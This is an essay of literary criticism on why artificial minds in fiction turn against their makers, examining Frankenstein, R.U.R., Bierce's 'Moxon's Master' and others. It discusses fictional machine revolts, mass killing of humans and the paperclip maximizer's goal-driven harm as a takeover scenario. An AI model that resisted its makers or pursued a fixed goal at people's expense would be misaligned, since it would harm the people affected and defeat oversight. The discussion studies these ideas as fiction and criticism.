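# How science fiction explains why artificial minds go wrong

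## Where stories say a machine's motives come from

Many science fiction stories about artificial minds, whether laboratory creatures, robots, ships' computers or programs, follow the same plot, in which the mind begins as a calm or obedient servant and ends by killing, ruling or hating the people around it. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the best-known early example. Later examples include Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", and Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Isaac Asimov, who wrote robot stories to counter this plot, called the fear behind it the Frankenstein complex.

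A machine that wants nothing cannot rebel, because refusing an order means preferring some other outcome. A writer who starts with such a machine and ends with a revolt has to give it a want along the way. The neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde raises this problem in *Scientific American*'s *Neuroscience in Fiction*, an essay on Harlan Ellison's story of a supercomputer that torments the last five humans alive. She asks whether conscious thought would lead to any action without even the most basic emotions, and where a machine's emotions would come from. In many stories, she observes, feelings and drives simply arrive with self-awareness. She thinks it at least as plausible that a conscious machine without emotions would do nothing at all.

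Her question is the right one, though the do-nothing answer probably goes too far. A chess program has no feelings that anyone knows of, but it still plays to win because its programmers gave it a goal. "Motive" can simply mean whatever makes a mind act one way rather than another. A writer who wants a machine to feel rage, contempt or boredom has more to explain, and critics who find no explanation call the result anthropomorphism.

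### Four sources of motive

The explanations that writers do give fall into four kinds, each illustrated here by a computer that runs a lighthouse. In a *physical change*, damage, tampering or an altered circuit gives the machine a new motive. For example, lightning fuses part of the computer, which then wants ships to hit the rocks. With *design*, the motive follows from the goals or rules that the makers built in, including goals that conflict or that the machine obeys too literally. For example, the builders told the computer to keep the lamp lit whatever happens, so it locks the keeper out when he comes to switch the lamp off for repairs.

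*Learned behaviour* means that the machine acquires its motives from experience, teaching or treatment. For example, smugglers lie to the computer and smash its cameras for years, until it wants every small boat sunk. *Imitation* means that the machine copies human traits from a person's mind, human conduct or human writing. For example, the engineers model the computer on a retired keeper, and it takes on his grudge against the shipping company along with his knowledge of the coast.

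The last two can look alike because copying is a way of learning. They differ in whether a person had the motive first. The smugglers had nothing against small boats, and the hatred is the computer's own response to them. But the keeper had his grudge before anyone built the computer.

Many stories mix the four. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of the idea of evolving machines, describes how a factory scientist in *R.U.R.* experiments with giving the robots more human-like feelings, such as pain and irritability, and the robots come to despise the people they work for. Their altered bodies, human traits and forced labour could each explain why.

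### The fall from impartiality

The fall from impartiality is the plot in which an artificial mind starts neutral, obedient or benevolent and later turns harmful. These are quite different kinds of machine, though any of them can have a calm voice. A neutral machine wants nothing, so it has no stake in anything, including its own survival. An obedient machine wants to do as its owner says, and it can do great harm without changing at all if the owner is wicked or words orders carelessly. A benevolent machine cares how people fare, so a writer who makes it turn cruel has to explain why it stopped caring as well as why it began to hate. It may also be dangerous while still kind, because of its idea of what is good for people.

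Writers can easily slip from one account of a machine's motives to another. Samuel Butler did so in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He imagined machines succeeding humans as the dominant species, with minds in "perpetual calm, the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants". A paragraph later, these machines treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, out of self-interest, because they need humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. This contradicts the earlier description, since machines without wants would not want repairs. The inconsistency doesn't hurt Butler's satire, which was at least half a joke, but it would badly weaken a story that depended on why a machine attacks its makers.

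A machine in a story can go wrong without its motive changing. The lighthouse computer ordered to keep its lamp lit still has the goal it had on the day it started work, but now a keeper has his hand on the switch. Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is a purer case, because its goal stays fixed while its means grow until people are in the way. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) includes it alongside HAL and Skynet in a test of how machines decide, describing an AI built to optimise paperclip production that considers turning people into paperclips.

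Strictly speaking, a machine is corrupted only if its motives change. A rough test is whether it would have done the same thing if it had faced its final situation on its first day. If so, nothing has corrupted it, however gentle it seemed in between. The test is harder to apply when the machine learns. Suppose the lighthouse computer always wanted a safe harbour, and the smugglers taught it that small boats are dangerous. Only its beliefs have changed, although a fisherman in a small boat would find it hard to tell this from a change of motive.

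### Olimpia, the Book of the Machines and Moxon's chess player

Early writers mostly left the machine's motives unstated. Clockwork figures in human form date from the eighteenth century. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* entry, their counterparts in fiction were either hoaxes or manifestations of diabolism, and gained agency only in the early twentieth century. E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Automata" (1814) fits that description well. It features a fortune-telling figure called the Talking Turk, and the encyclopedia's entry on Hoffmann notes that he neither confirms nor denies its powers.

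In Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), the student Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, an automaton that his physics professor passes off as a daughter. She sits for hours with her hands folded, and she plays the piano and dances with unnerving regularity. She answers his declarations of love with "Ah, ah!" and says "good night, dearest" when he leaves. From her sighs, Nathanael imagines a deep mind that understands his poetry, although a friend tells him that she moves as if by clockwork. He learns that his friend is right when he walks in on her two makers fighting over her and sees black holes where her eyes should be, and he goes mad.

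Humans commit all the violence in this story. Nathanael tries to strangle the professor, and earlier he calls his living fiancée, Clara, an "accursed automaton" because she wants him to burn a poem. Olimpia has no motives, so she cannot turn bad. Hoffmann is writing about how readily people attribute motives to her. Afterwards the town's nervous lovers ask their sweethearts to dance a little out of time and to talk in a way that requires real thought and feeling.

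Butler returned to his machines in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator translates a treatise called *The Book of the Machines*. The treatise argues from evolution that machines could become conscious. The earth was once a hot cinder, and an observer would have sworn that nothing conscious could come of it. Consciousness did appear, so a further kind of mind may too. A mollusc has little consciousness, and machines have advanced far faster than molluscs did. The treatise also describes a plant that closes on flies but ignores raindrops, and a potato in a cellar that sends its shoots towards the window. Either such mechanical behaviour already involves some consciousness, and the higher machines may have the germ of it, or humans descend from things that had none, and machines might also produce conscious descendants.

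Butler's chapter in *Erewhon* opens with machine consciousness, although a KQED piece on malignant machines in film says he barely touched on it. Butler doesn't explain what conscious machines would want. He says that a new phase of mind would be too foreign for human experience to help in conceiving it, and he warns against placing "much trust in the moral sense of any machine". His machines can displace humanity without a motive or anything resembling a rebellion. As Taylor and Dorin explain, people in *Erewhon* keep improving machines because they benefit from it, and the machines evolve as parasites on that preference.

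Alfred Marshall, a contemporary of Butler's who later helped found neoclassical economics, came closer to explaining how a machine's wants could evolve. Around 1867 he described to a Cambridge debating society a machine whose "brain" was a mass of wheels joined by bands. A band tightened whenever its two wheels turned together, so the machine learned by association. Marshall added that the machine might build others like itself with slight variations, and that those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest. Instincts would then accumulate over generations. This account is hard to place among the four sources because the motives come from a process that resembles design but has no designer.

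Ambrose Bierce has the opposite problem in "Moxon's Master" (1899), where he offers too many explanations. Moxon, an inventor, tells the narrator that machines think about the work they are doing. When a thumping comes from his workshop, Moxon goes in and, after a scuffle, returns with four bloody scratches on his cheek and says a machine in there lost its temper. Later that night the narrator comes back and finds Moxon playing chess against a squat figure in a fez, which shrugs as if irritated and strikes the table. Moxon declares checkmate and steps behind his chair. The automaton whirs and shakes, then lunges across the table and strangles him.

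The reader can take the cause of the killing to be anger at losing the game. Moxon's own philosophy suggests imitation, because he holds that matter absorbs some of its maker's "intelligence and purpose", and that more complex machines absorb more. The narrator, listening to the whirring, thinks of a mechanism that has slipped free of some controlling part, which would be a physical cause. Moxon had also blamed the first scuffle on his leaving a machine running with nothing to act on. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. The shrug and the blow on the table suggest temper, but the scratches show that the machine was violent before this game began. A flash of light shows a look of tranquil thought on the killer's face, but the face is painted, so its expression is not evidence of a motive.

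The automaton in Bierce's "Moxon's Master" may not be a machine at all. Bierce's readers knew of the Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that toured Europe and America and fooled audiences for nearly eighty years with a human chess master inside. Library of America (2018), in its introduction to the story, recounts Edgar Allan Poe's argument that a pure machine would always win, and Bierce's machine loses. The critic Everett Bleiler thought a jealous woman was hidden inside it, while Franz Rottensteiner thought it was Moxon's workman Haley, as a jealous lover. Canty (1996), in *The Meaning of "Moxon's Master"*, agreed on Haley but thought that he and Moxon were staging a mock murder when lightning struck the house. If any of them is right, the motive is an ordinary human one. These readings have few followers and rely heavily on things Bierce never mentions, but the narrator leaves room for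 them. Asked years later whether he knows that the automaton killed its inventor, he says he would "answer less confidently".

Bierce's story is doubtful as the first to suggest that artificial intelligence could become sinister, though Library of America's *Ambrose Bierce (1842–1914?)* page says it almost certainly was. Butler's treatise had urged the destruction of machines a generation earlier, and in *The Wreck of the World* (1889), a novel by Reginald Colebrooke Reade under the name William Grove, sentient machines revolt against humanity. Bierce's story differs in making the cause of one killing a puzzle.

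### Questions for each story

Any such story raises the same questions: what the mind was like before, what changed, whom the author blames, whether somebody could have prevented the harm, and whether the story's evidence supports its explanation. Moxon's machine was already dangerous, and Bierce never shows it harmless, so there is no loss of impartiality to explain. The change may have been a lost game or a slipped part. If Bierce blames anyone, it is Moxon, for building the machine and sitting down to play with it. Moxon could have prevented the harm at any time after the scratches. The evidence gives a little support to several explanations and firm support to none.

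A fictional machine's motives need to be checked against the work itself, because memory is a poor guide to them. Sermanet and colleagues built their test from a language model's accounts, from memory, of books and films, and they report that it got Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, wrong. In the model's account, Skynet launches its missiles as a logical step to preserve the planet's future, but in the film it does so because it sees humans as a threat to itself. The model had replaced self-defence with a kind of benevolence.

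The cases here are Frankenstein's creature, Čapek's robots, the machines of Asimov and Jack Williamson, HAL, the damaged and copied minds of television and games, the war computers, the machines that have to learn right from wrong, and the language models trained on text about all of them. They are useful because the explanations differ so much. For the same reason, they are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often science fiction's machines go bad or which explanation its writers like best.

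## Frankenstein's creature: a kind nature spoiled by treatment

Mary Shelley was eighteen when she began *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus*, which was published anonymously in 1818. Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, builds a man out of materials from graves, dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses, brings him to life and runs away. By the end, the creature, who is never named, has killed Victor's young brother, best friend and wife, and has let an innocent servant hang for the first murder.

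Unlike Bierce's chess player, which strangles Moxon without a word, Shelley's creature explains his behaviour. His account fills most of the middle volume of the 1818 text, which is available on Project Gutenberg. He says that he began life kind and that people's treatment of him changed him. This is a nearly pure case of learned behaviour, and he describes it in enough detail for a reader to check.

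### An education through a crack in the wall

Victor spends nearly two years making the creature without considering what the creature will want. He builds him eight feet tall because smaller parts would slow the work, and he looks forward to the gratitude of a new species. But when the creature opens his eyes, Victor finds him hideous and flees to bed. The creature follows, lifts the bed-curtain, makes some sounds, grins and holds out a hand, and Victor runs downstairs. The next day, Victor claps his hands for joy when he finds that the creature has gone.

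The creature's memories begin in a blur, when he cannot tell sight from hearing or smell. In the forest outside the town, he slowly learns to tell them apart. He likes the moon and the birdsong. He finds a fire left by beggars, enjoys its warmth, then puts his hand in the embers and wonders how the same fire can both please and hurt him. When he meets people, a shepherd shrieks and runs from him, and villagers drive him out with stones.

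The creature hides in a hovel built against a cottage and spends most of a year watching the family inside through a crack. They are a blind old man named De Lacey and his grown children, Felix and Agatha. At first the creature steals their food. When he notices that the young people are going hungry so that their father can eat, he stops, lives on nuts and berries, and gathers their firewood at night. The family marvel at the woodpile and talk of a "good spirit". Nobody knows he is there, so he is not doing it for thanks. This help is the best evidence in the book that he was once kind, though the reader has only his word for it.

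The creature learns to speak by matching sounds to things, beginning with fire, milk, bread and wood. Then Safie, the woman Felix loves, arrives knowing no French, and the creature follows her lessons from next door. Her textbook is Volney's *Ruins of Empires*, a radical history of how civilisations decay. Before hearing it read, he could not imagine how one man could murder another. He also learns about property, rank and family, and realises he has none of them.

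One night he finds a bag with three more books. He learns gloom from *The Sorrows of Werter*, Goethe's novel about a young man who kills himself over love. He learns to admire great men from Plutarch's *Lives*, and prefers the peaceful lawgivers to the warriors, though he says he might have felt differently if a young soldier in love with slaughter had first introduced him to humanity. He reads Milton's *Paradise Lost* as a true history and compares himself with Adam, who also began without relations but had a maker who looked after him. Satan, who envies the happy, seems a closer match. Finally he deciphers the papers in the coat he took from the laboratory. They are Victor's journal of the months before the creature came to life, and they record how much Victor loathed the sight of him.

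Anne McWhir argues in *Teaching the Monster to Read* (1990) that this education is what ruins the creature. He believes every book he reads, even though the books contradict one another. Volney's scepticism about religion should have made him wary of Milton. He is stronger and hardier than any human, but he takes each difference as proof that he is a monster. He recoils from his reflection only after he has accepted the cottagers' faces as the standard.

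Her argument explains his self-disgust well but his loneliness less well, since the villagers threw stones at him before he could read. Milton gave him a role to play, that of Satan. The creature calls himself "the fallen angel", and when he describes his last murder he says "Evil thenceforth became my good", which is almost Satan's own line. To that extent he is imitating human writing, as Čapek's robots also claim to do.

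### Rejection, William and the request for a mate

The creature's plan for meeting the family is sensible. He waits until De Lacey, who is blind, is alone, so that the old man will hear his voice before anyone sees his face. De Lacey offers to help him. Then the others come home, Agatha faints, and Felix beats the creature with a stick. The creature could tear Felix apart but holds back. That night he declares war on humanity, but by the next afternoon he has decided that he was hasty and should try the father again. The family has already fled. He burns down the empty cottage and sets out for Geneva to find Victor. On the way he pulls a drowning girl from a river, and the man with her shoots him.

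Near Geneva, the creature sees a little boy and hopes to bring him up as a friend, thinking him too young to have learned a horror of ugliness. The boy screams that he is an ogre and reveals that his own name is Frankenstein. The creature tells the boy he will be his first victim, grips his throat "to silence him", and finds him dead. In *Making a Monster*, Anne Mellor (1988) describes the killing as perhaps unintentional and, shortly afterwards, as calculated. Shelley's text allows both readings. The creature then exults over the body, takes a portrait from it, and deliberately hides the portrait in the dress of Justine Moritz, a servant of the Frankensteins, who is hanged for the murder.

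The creature confronts Victor on a glacier above Chamonix and sums up his case: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." He asks for a female creature as ugly as himself and promises that the two of them will go to South America and live on acorns and berries. In effect, he predicts that if loneliness made him malicious, company should cure him.

Victor agrees and sets to work on a remote Scottish island, but then begins to worry. The female might be worse than the male, she has promised nothing, the two might detest each other, and they might breed. Victor tears her to pieces while the creature watches through the window. Mellor points out that Victor never considers making a female who cannot have children. His other worries are more reasonable, but because he destroys her, nobody finds out whether the creature was right. The creature kills Victor's friend Henry Clerval and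 then, on Victor's wedding night, his bride, Elizabeth. Victor hunts him into the Arctic and dies aboard the explorer Robert Walton's ship.

### Locke, Rousseau and Godwin

The idea that treatment shapes character is older than Shelley's novel. John Locke had argued that the mind starts as blank paper and that experience writes on it. Lee Heller quotes his estimate that "Nine Parts of Ten" of the people one meets are good or evil, useful or not, because of their education. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that people begin good and that society spoils them. In *Emile*, his book on education, he wrote that a person nobody had brought up "would be more of a monster than the rest", and he blamed children's moral failings on mothers who did not nurse them. According to Mellor, Mary Shelley read both *Emile* and Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1816, the year she began the novel.

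The third influence was her father, William Godwin, to whom she dedicated the book. He was an anarchist who, according to the science writer Philip Ball (2016), thought that government corrupts society. His *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) traced people's characters to their circumstances. McWhir quotes a passage where he says that the causes that awaken a mind reach the graceful and the deformed alike. The creature is a hard case for that view because his mind awakens splendidly, yet people still reject him for his face.

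Rousseau's philosophy suggests that the creature was good at the start, while Locke's suggests that he was blank paper. The creature agrees with Rousseau when he says that he was benevolent and good. Mellor thinks the account of his development is closer to Locke and to David Hartley, a philosopher who traced adult conduct to early sensations of pleasure and pain. McWhir likewise considers him amoral at first. The novel mostly supports Mellor and McWhir. In the forest he has nobody to be good or bad to, and his remark about the soldier implies that he owes his gentleness to the De Laceys. He is not quite blank paper, though, since he can walk and dress himself on his first night.

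If that is right, the creature's upbringing would explain his kindness as well as the cruelty he blames on it. He would have learned to be kind from the cottagers before Felix beat him with a stick, which helped to make him cruel.

### The killer's own plea

The creature's account of himself comes from a murderer who wants something. Victor warns Walton that the creature is eloquent, and when Walton meets the creature over Victor's body, he feels pity and then remembers the warning. Some evidence supports the story. The creature has copies of Safie's letters, which show that the family existed but not how he felt about them. The reader also gets the creature's speech through Victor, who hates him and had no motive to improve it.

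On his deathbed Victor speaks of the creature's "unparalleled malignity and selfishness" and finds no fault with his own conduct. Mellor calls this self-deception, because Victor never asks whether care in infancy would have prevented the malignity. He is also a poor witness to the creature's early character, because he fled from it. Even so, he partly accepted the creature's account when he heard it on the glacier, thinking there was some justice in it and recalling the virtues the creature had shown at first.

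Other characters in the novel are a bigger problem for the plea, because misery does not make fiends of them. Felix loses his fortune and his country after rescuing a man who then betrays him, but he still picks flowers for his sister. Justine's mother treated her badly, and she dies for a crime she did not commit, but she never turns on anyone.

When the creature asks for a mate, he gives a better version of his theory: "My vices are the children of a forced solitude that I abhor." Felix had a family, and Justine had the Frankensteins. Nobody else in the book is as alone as the creature, so the other characters' behaviour neither refutes nor confirms his claim. Victor, for example, behaves badly when he abandons the creature, but he had loving parents and devoted friends.

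Even if solitude caused the creature's hatred, it did not necessarily determine how he acted on it. In his final speech he tells Walton that he was the slave of an impulse he detested, then says he had "no choice" but to adapt himself to "an element which I had willingly chosen". These claims seem to contradict each other, though he is probably sincere. The earlier scenes suggest that he could choose. He held back when Felix was hitting him, though he was angry and strong enough to kill. Framing Justine took calm thought, and before killing Elizabeth he felt pity for Victor and horror at himself. His treatment convincingly explains his wish for revenge, but it is a much weaker excuse for the murders. By the end he doesn't offer it as a full excuse. He calls himself a wretch and promises to burn himself to death.

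The creature's motives change over the story. On his first night he reached out a hand to Frankenstein, whom he later ruined. No one can show a similar change in Moxon's machine.

### Fate in the 1831 edition

Most readers have read the version of the novel that Shelley revised for a cheap series in 1831. In a new introduction, she described her changes as "principally those of style". Edward James's *Frankenstein 1818 and 1831* (2018) lists 44 places with major changes, most of which concern Victor. In the 1831 text, Victor recalls nearly giving up the studies that ruined him and concludes that "Destiny was too potent". He says an Angel of Destruction led him to his first professor.

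*Revising Frankenstein* (Mellor, 1988) argues that the 1831 edition takes away Victor's freedom. In the 1818 edition, he could have abandoned the experiment or cared for the creature. In the 1831 edition, he is controlled by outside forces, and his only real error is making a living being at all. Mellor connects the change with Mary Shelley's losses between the two editions, which included the deaths of two children and her husband, Percy Shelley.

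Some readers might object that the talk of fate is only Victor making excuses. Mellor replies that the women talk the same way, which helps her case a little. But Elizabeth says only that unchanging laws govern her quiet home, and Justine submits to the will of Heaven, as a pious woman facing execution might in any novel. The talk of fate could still be Victor making excuses, though Shelley certainly gave him many more of them.

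The revision offers a rival explanation of the creature. Victor now speaks of having given him "a soul still more monstrous" than his body, as if the evil had been there from the start. Crossref-it.info's study guide *More on some differences between the texts of 1818 and 1831* notes that the new edition also drops the lines from *Paradise Lost* in which Adam asks whether he ever requested to be made. Those lines stood on the title page of each volume in 1818, and Mellor describes them as the cry of an unfairly punished child.

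Shelley's revision hardly changes the creature's own story, and he still blames misery. As James shows, the main addition makes him look worse. He bends over the sleeping Justine, imagines her waking and denouncing him, and decides that she must be punished for the murder because he can never have a woman's love: "The crime had its source in her." He does to Justine what he accuses Victor of doing to him. Shelley also cuts a line in which he says only a companion could make him harmless, and has him demand an answer instead.

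### A stolen brain and a cruel father

The first edition consisted of five hundred copies. According to The New York Review of Books, the stage made the story popular, beginning in 1823 with *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein*. In that play the creature cannot speak, so the audience never hears his defence.

James Whale's 1931 film also has a silent creature, played by Boris Karloff, but gives a new explanation for why he goes wrong. A medical lecturer shows his students two brains, one normal and one from a criminal, and points out defects that he thinks match the criminal's violent life. Frankenstein's assistant, Fritz, breaks in to steal the normal brain, drops it and takes the criminal's instead. When Frankenstein finds out, he dismisses the brain as dead tissue, but the lecturer is sure that only evil can come of it. The film replaces mistreatment with a physical defect as the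 cause, and because the creature has this brain from the start, he is never innocent.

The rest of the film doesn't fit the idea that the stolen brain makes the creature violent. His first expressive act is to raise his hands towards the light from a skylight. Fritz then frightens him with a torch, the men mistake his panic for an attack, and they chain him in a cellar, where Fritz torments him with fire and a whip until the creature kills him. The creature also strangles the lecturer, who is about to dissect him. He drowns a little girl who has been floating flowers on a lake with him, apparently because he has run out of flowers and expects her to float too. Fear, self-defence and ignorance explain all three deaths, so the killings would make just as much sense without the scene of the stolen brain.

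In Guillermo del Toro's 2025 film, the creature again goes wrong because of how he is treated, and the mistreatment begins a generation earlier. Victor's father, a surgeon, strikes him when he gets his lessons wrong. Victor in turn chains up the newly made creature, loses patience with him because he learns only the word "Victor", and sets fire to the building with him inside. A blind old man is kind to the creature, but when wolves kill the old man, his family blames the creature and shoots him.

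Del Toro also removes the creature's worst crimes. The creature doesn't strangle a child or frame a servant, and Elizabeth dies from a bullet that Victor fires at him. He does kill sailors while hunting Victor, but at the end Victor asks his forgiveness and gets it. The creature's plea is much easier to accept than in the novel because he has done less wrong.

### Flesh rather than machinery

Shelley's creature eats, bleeds and feels the cold, unlike a machine. Shelley had read the materialist philosophy of Baron d'Holbach. McWhir suggests that, according to that philosophy, Victor creates nothing and only starts a natural process, which would make the creature simply an unusual man.

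Where an artificial mind's motives come from does not depend on what the mind is made of. Victor builds a thinking being without choosing what it will want, and he realises this only when he is halfway through making a second, "of whose dispositions I was alike ignorant". Many makers of robots and computers in later fiction are in the same position. Brian Aldiss called *Frankenstein* "the first real novel of science fiction", a label that *In Shelley's Wake* (Bedford, 2018) describes as contentious. Robot stories inherited the novel's plot of a creation that turns on its maker, but often left out the creature's year at the cottage. Stories about machines that people bring up, like children or pets, have kept more of Shelley's explanation that the creature went wrong because of how it was treated.

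Mary Shelley doesn't have to explain why the creature feels hunger, pain and a longing for company from early on, because readers expect living things to feel them. Neglect can hurt him only because he already wants something from other people. A robot left alone in a laboratory might not mind, so a writer who gives it the creature's grievance must first explain why it wanted company.

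## R.U.R.: six explanations for one robot revolt

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* takes place at a factory that sells artificial workers with no wants. Ten years after the opening scene, the workers kill every human except one. The characters offer six explanations for the revolt and argue about several of them while the robots surround the house. The play was published in 1920 and first performed early in 1921. Čapek's brother Josef coined the word "robot" from the Czech *robota*, which means drudgery or servitude, according to Jerz's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (2002).

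The robots are flesh rather than metal. The factory mixes their material like dough, spins their nerves and veins in a mill, and puts the parts together on an assembly line. Their designer thought mostly about what they would want, which Victor Frankenstein never considered when he made his creature.

### The worker with the fewest needs

Harry Domin, director of the robot factory, tells its history to a young visitor, Helena Glory. Old Rossum, a biologist, set out to prove that God was unnecessary by making a man, complete with tonsils and appendix. The work took ten years, and the man lived for three days. Rossum's nephew, who thought like an engineer, found this ridiculous. He reasoned that feeling happy, playing the violin and going for walks don't help anyone weave or add up, and that the best worker is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs. So young Rossum "threw out the man and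 put in the robot", as Domin says in David Wyllie's translation of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (2010).

Helena refuses to believe that Domin's typist, Sulla, is a robot. To convince her, Domin orders another robot, Marius, to take Sulla away and have her cut open. Sulla doesn't object. She says that she doesn't understand dying and that she would stop moving. Marius says that he doesn't understand pity, and he isn't afraid of death either. The robots obey orders, apparently without any desire to do so. Domin explains that they cannot cling to life because they get no pleasure from it. Hallemeier, who runs the institute for robot psychology, adds that they have no will, passions or sense of taste, and that they love nothing, not even themselves.

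Persuasion has no effect on the robots. Helena represents the League of Humanity, which wants to free them, and Domin cheerfully invites her to lecture them. Missionaries, anarchists and the Salvation Army have already tried. The robots remember every word and do nothing about it. Domin says they could repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia after hearing it once, but they never think of anything new.

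Two of Domin's remarks suggest that the robots are not quite so empty. He mentions that new robots have to get used to existing, and that the factory leaves a little room for natural development. He also says, in Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), that old Rossum's living matter had "a raging thirst for life". Domin attaches no importance to either remark, and nobody mentions them again when the killing starts.

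### Cramp, pain and Helena's request

Hallemeier mentions the first sign of trouble when Helena asks whether robots ever show courage. Now and then, he says, one of them goes silent, smashes whatever it is holding, or stands still and grinds its teeth. The staff call this "robot cramp" and scrap the robot. Hallemeier compares it to epilepsy, and Domin calls it a production fault. Helena insists it is the robots' soul, and Fabry, the technical director, asks whether she thinks a soul begins with grinding teeth.

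A manufacturing fault is a sensible first guess at the cause of the cramp, since the factory makes fifteen thousand robots a day. The managers never check, though, because they destroy every robot that gets it. The cramp appears years before anyone tries to make the robots more human, so if it is a refusal to work, some robots could refuse from the start.

In the same scene, Dr Gall, the head of research, is developing nerves for pain. Young Rossum simplified the nervous system too much, and robots push their hands into machines or smash their own heads because it doesn't hurt. Pain will protect them from damage. When Helena asks whether pain will make them happier, Gall says it will make them less happy but will be a technical improvement.

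Pain would give a robot its first reason to prefer one thing to another. That alone wouldn't give it a reason to exterminate humanity, since a robot that has burned its hand might only become more careful near furnaces. Čapek doesn't say how many robots receive the new nerves. One robot, Radius, certainly feels pain ten years later, because he winces when Gall sticks a needle in his hand. In the last act another robot comes closer than anyone else to naming pain as a cause, saying that "pain and horror" have turned them from machines into something more.

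Gall gives the third explanation in the second act, ten years into Helena's marriage to Domin, while the robots stand silently outside her window. He confesses that he secretly changed the robots' character, chiefly their irritability. He says they stopped being machines, became aware of their strength and began to hate people. He claims the experiment was his own idea, but Helena comes in and says he is lying to protect her. She had begged him for years to give the robots a soul. Gall had told her he could alter only their physiology, but he loved her and could not refuse.

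Helena had been afraid that the robots would come to hate people. She thought that if they were a little more like people, they would understand people and couldn't hate them so much. Domin replies, "Nobody could hate man as much as man!" He adds that if you give a man a stone, he'll throw it at you.

Many later stories share the idea in Domin's reply that making machines more human makes them more dangerous. Roughly, the argument is that a robot that feels nothing can neither love nor hate its owners. To make it capable of sympathy, a designer has to give it feelings, but human feelings also include pride, resentment and the wish to rule, and the designer may not be able to supply sympathy without them. If the robot is also stronger than a person and has an owner, it may well show resentment first. Helena was trying to prevent a hatred that, according to Hallemeier, the original robots could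 not feel.

Helena's plan was less foolish than this makes it sound. She asked for the robots to have souls, but they became irritable, and irritability doesn't represent human nature well. Gall also made two robots called Primus and Helena, the latter named after her, who fall in love in the last act and offer to die in each other's place. His methods therefore produced devotion as well as hatred. They seem to have widened the range of things a robot could want without determining which it would want most.

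Radius is the clearest failure of Helena's plan, because she was kind to him. Gall gave him the biggest brain in the world, and Helena had him put in the library so that he could read everything and show that robots were as good as people. On the morning of the revolt, he has a fit and smashes some of the factory's moulds. Gall examines him and decides that the fit was something like rage or defiance, not cramp. When Helena asks Radius whether anyone has harmed him, he doesn't name any injury. He says that people only give orders and cannot work as robots do. He tells her he wants no master, and then that he wants to be the master of people. She writes a note that saves him from the scrap heap, and a few hours later he leads the attack. Frankenstein's creature said that company would have cured him of malice, but Helena's kindness did not stop Radius from turning on people.

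### Weapons and orders

In the years before the revolt, according to Helena, workers rose up and smashed robots. The robots were given weapons to defend themselves and killed a great many people. Then governments bought robots as soldiers. Helena's nurse, Nana, reads aloud from a week-old newspaper that robot soldiers have massacred more than seven hundred thousand people. Helena notices in the report that they did it on their commander's orders.

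During the siege, Gall says that teaching robots to fight was a crime against humanity. Alquist, the builder, answers that the crime was making them at all. After the massacre, one of the robots gives an explanation similar to Gall's, saying that robots had to become the masters because people gave them weapons.

The weapons help explain how the robots could win, but they are less useful for explaining why the robots wanted to. Military service may also have taught robots that killed civilians on command to treat such killing as ordinary work. Domin clearly believes that robots can learn hostility, since he plans to teach it to them. Less than half an hour before the attack, when he thinks the revolt is over, he announces that every country will have its own factory making robots of its own colour and language. Their makers will train them to hate the robots from every other factory, so that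 they can never unite.

The robots' leaflet calling for revolt is written as an order to the robots of the world to exterminate humanity, spare the factories, railways and mines, and then return to work. When the robots storm the house, Radius asks each group in turn whether it has finished, and each says yes. Two robots drag in Alquist and ask whether to kill him. Radius orders them to kill him, then changes his mind and orders them to spare him because he works with his hands, and they obey both times.

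Most of the robots may have acquired no new motive. On the day Helena arrived, Marius was ready to take Sulla to be cut open because Domin told him to. A robot like Marius that kills a family because Radius tells it to has changed commanders rather than become corrupt. Čapek never explains why it would obey a robot instead of its owner.

### Busman's one in a million

Busman, the commercial director, is doing his accounts when Gall confesses to altering robots. He asks when Gall began and how many he altered. Gall answers that he began three years ago and altered a few hundred at most. Busman says that makes one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, so the change has practically no significance, and Fabry agrees.

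If the 300 to 500 altered robots were one in a million, there were 300 to 500 million robots. At the fifteen thousand a day that Domin quoted to Helena, the factory would have needed about 55 years to make even 300 million, so production must have grown greatly. In the 1923 version, a robot reports a year after the revolt that eight million robots have died that year and that none will be left within twenty years. At a steady eight million deaths a year, that gives a rough total of 160 million robots, or one altered robot for every few hundred thousand. Busman has exaggerated a little, but his argument would work just as well with 160 million.

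Busman blames the number of robots. Once they became stronger than people, he says, a revolt was bound to happen. He doesn't blame the managers much, because they never controlled production. Everyone wanted robots, and every greedy little order "added its own pebble to the avalanche". Gall has already told Helena that a crowd would lynch anyone who tried to stop production. In Čapek's 1923 text, Gall adds that universities were petitioning for limits, while the shareholders refused and governments demanded more robots for their armies.

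Busman's account explains why nobody prevented the disaster, but it is weaker on the robots' motive because it assumes that anything strong enough to rule will want to. The opening scene gives strong reason to doubt that. Three hundred million robots like Sulla would be no more likely to seize power than the same number of typewriters. Radius makes the same assumption when he announces from the barricades that whoever wishes to live must dominate.

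Busman's arithmetic is also irrelevant if the altered robots are leaders, because one leader can command a million others. Fabry points through the window at the robot who was giving orders at the harbour that morning, and Helena recognises Radius. Fabry aims his revolver, and she begs him not to shoot.

The play has a second altered leader, whom the managers forget. In the first act Helena asks Gall what became of the best robot he ever made. Gall says it was Damon, and that a firm in Le Havre bought him. The first robot union forms in Le Havre and issues a call to all the robots of the world. Domin cannot think who could have started it, since no human agitator ever managed to rouse a robot. Gall and Helena both know where Damon went, but neither mentions the connection, even when Busman calls the alteration insignificant. In the last act Damon arrives from Le Havre as the head of the robots'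 government.

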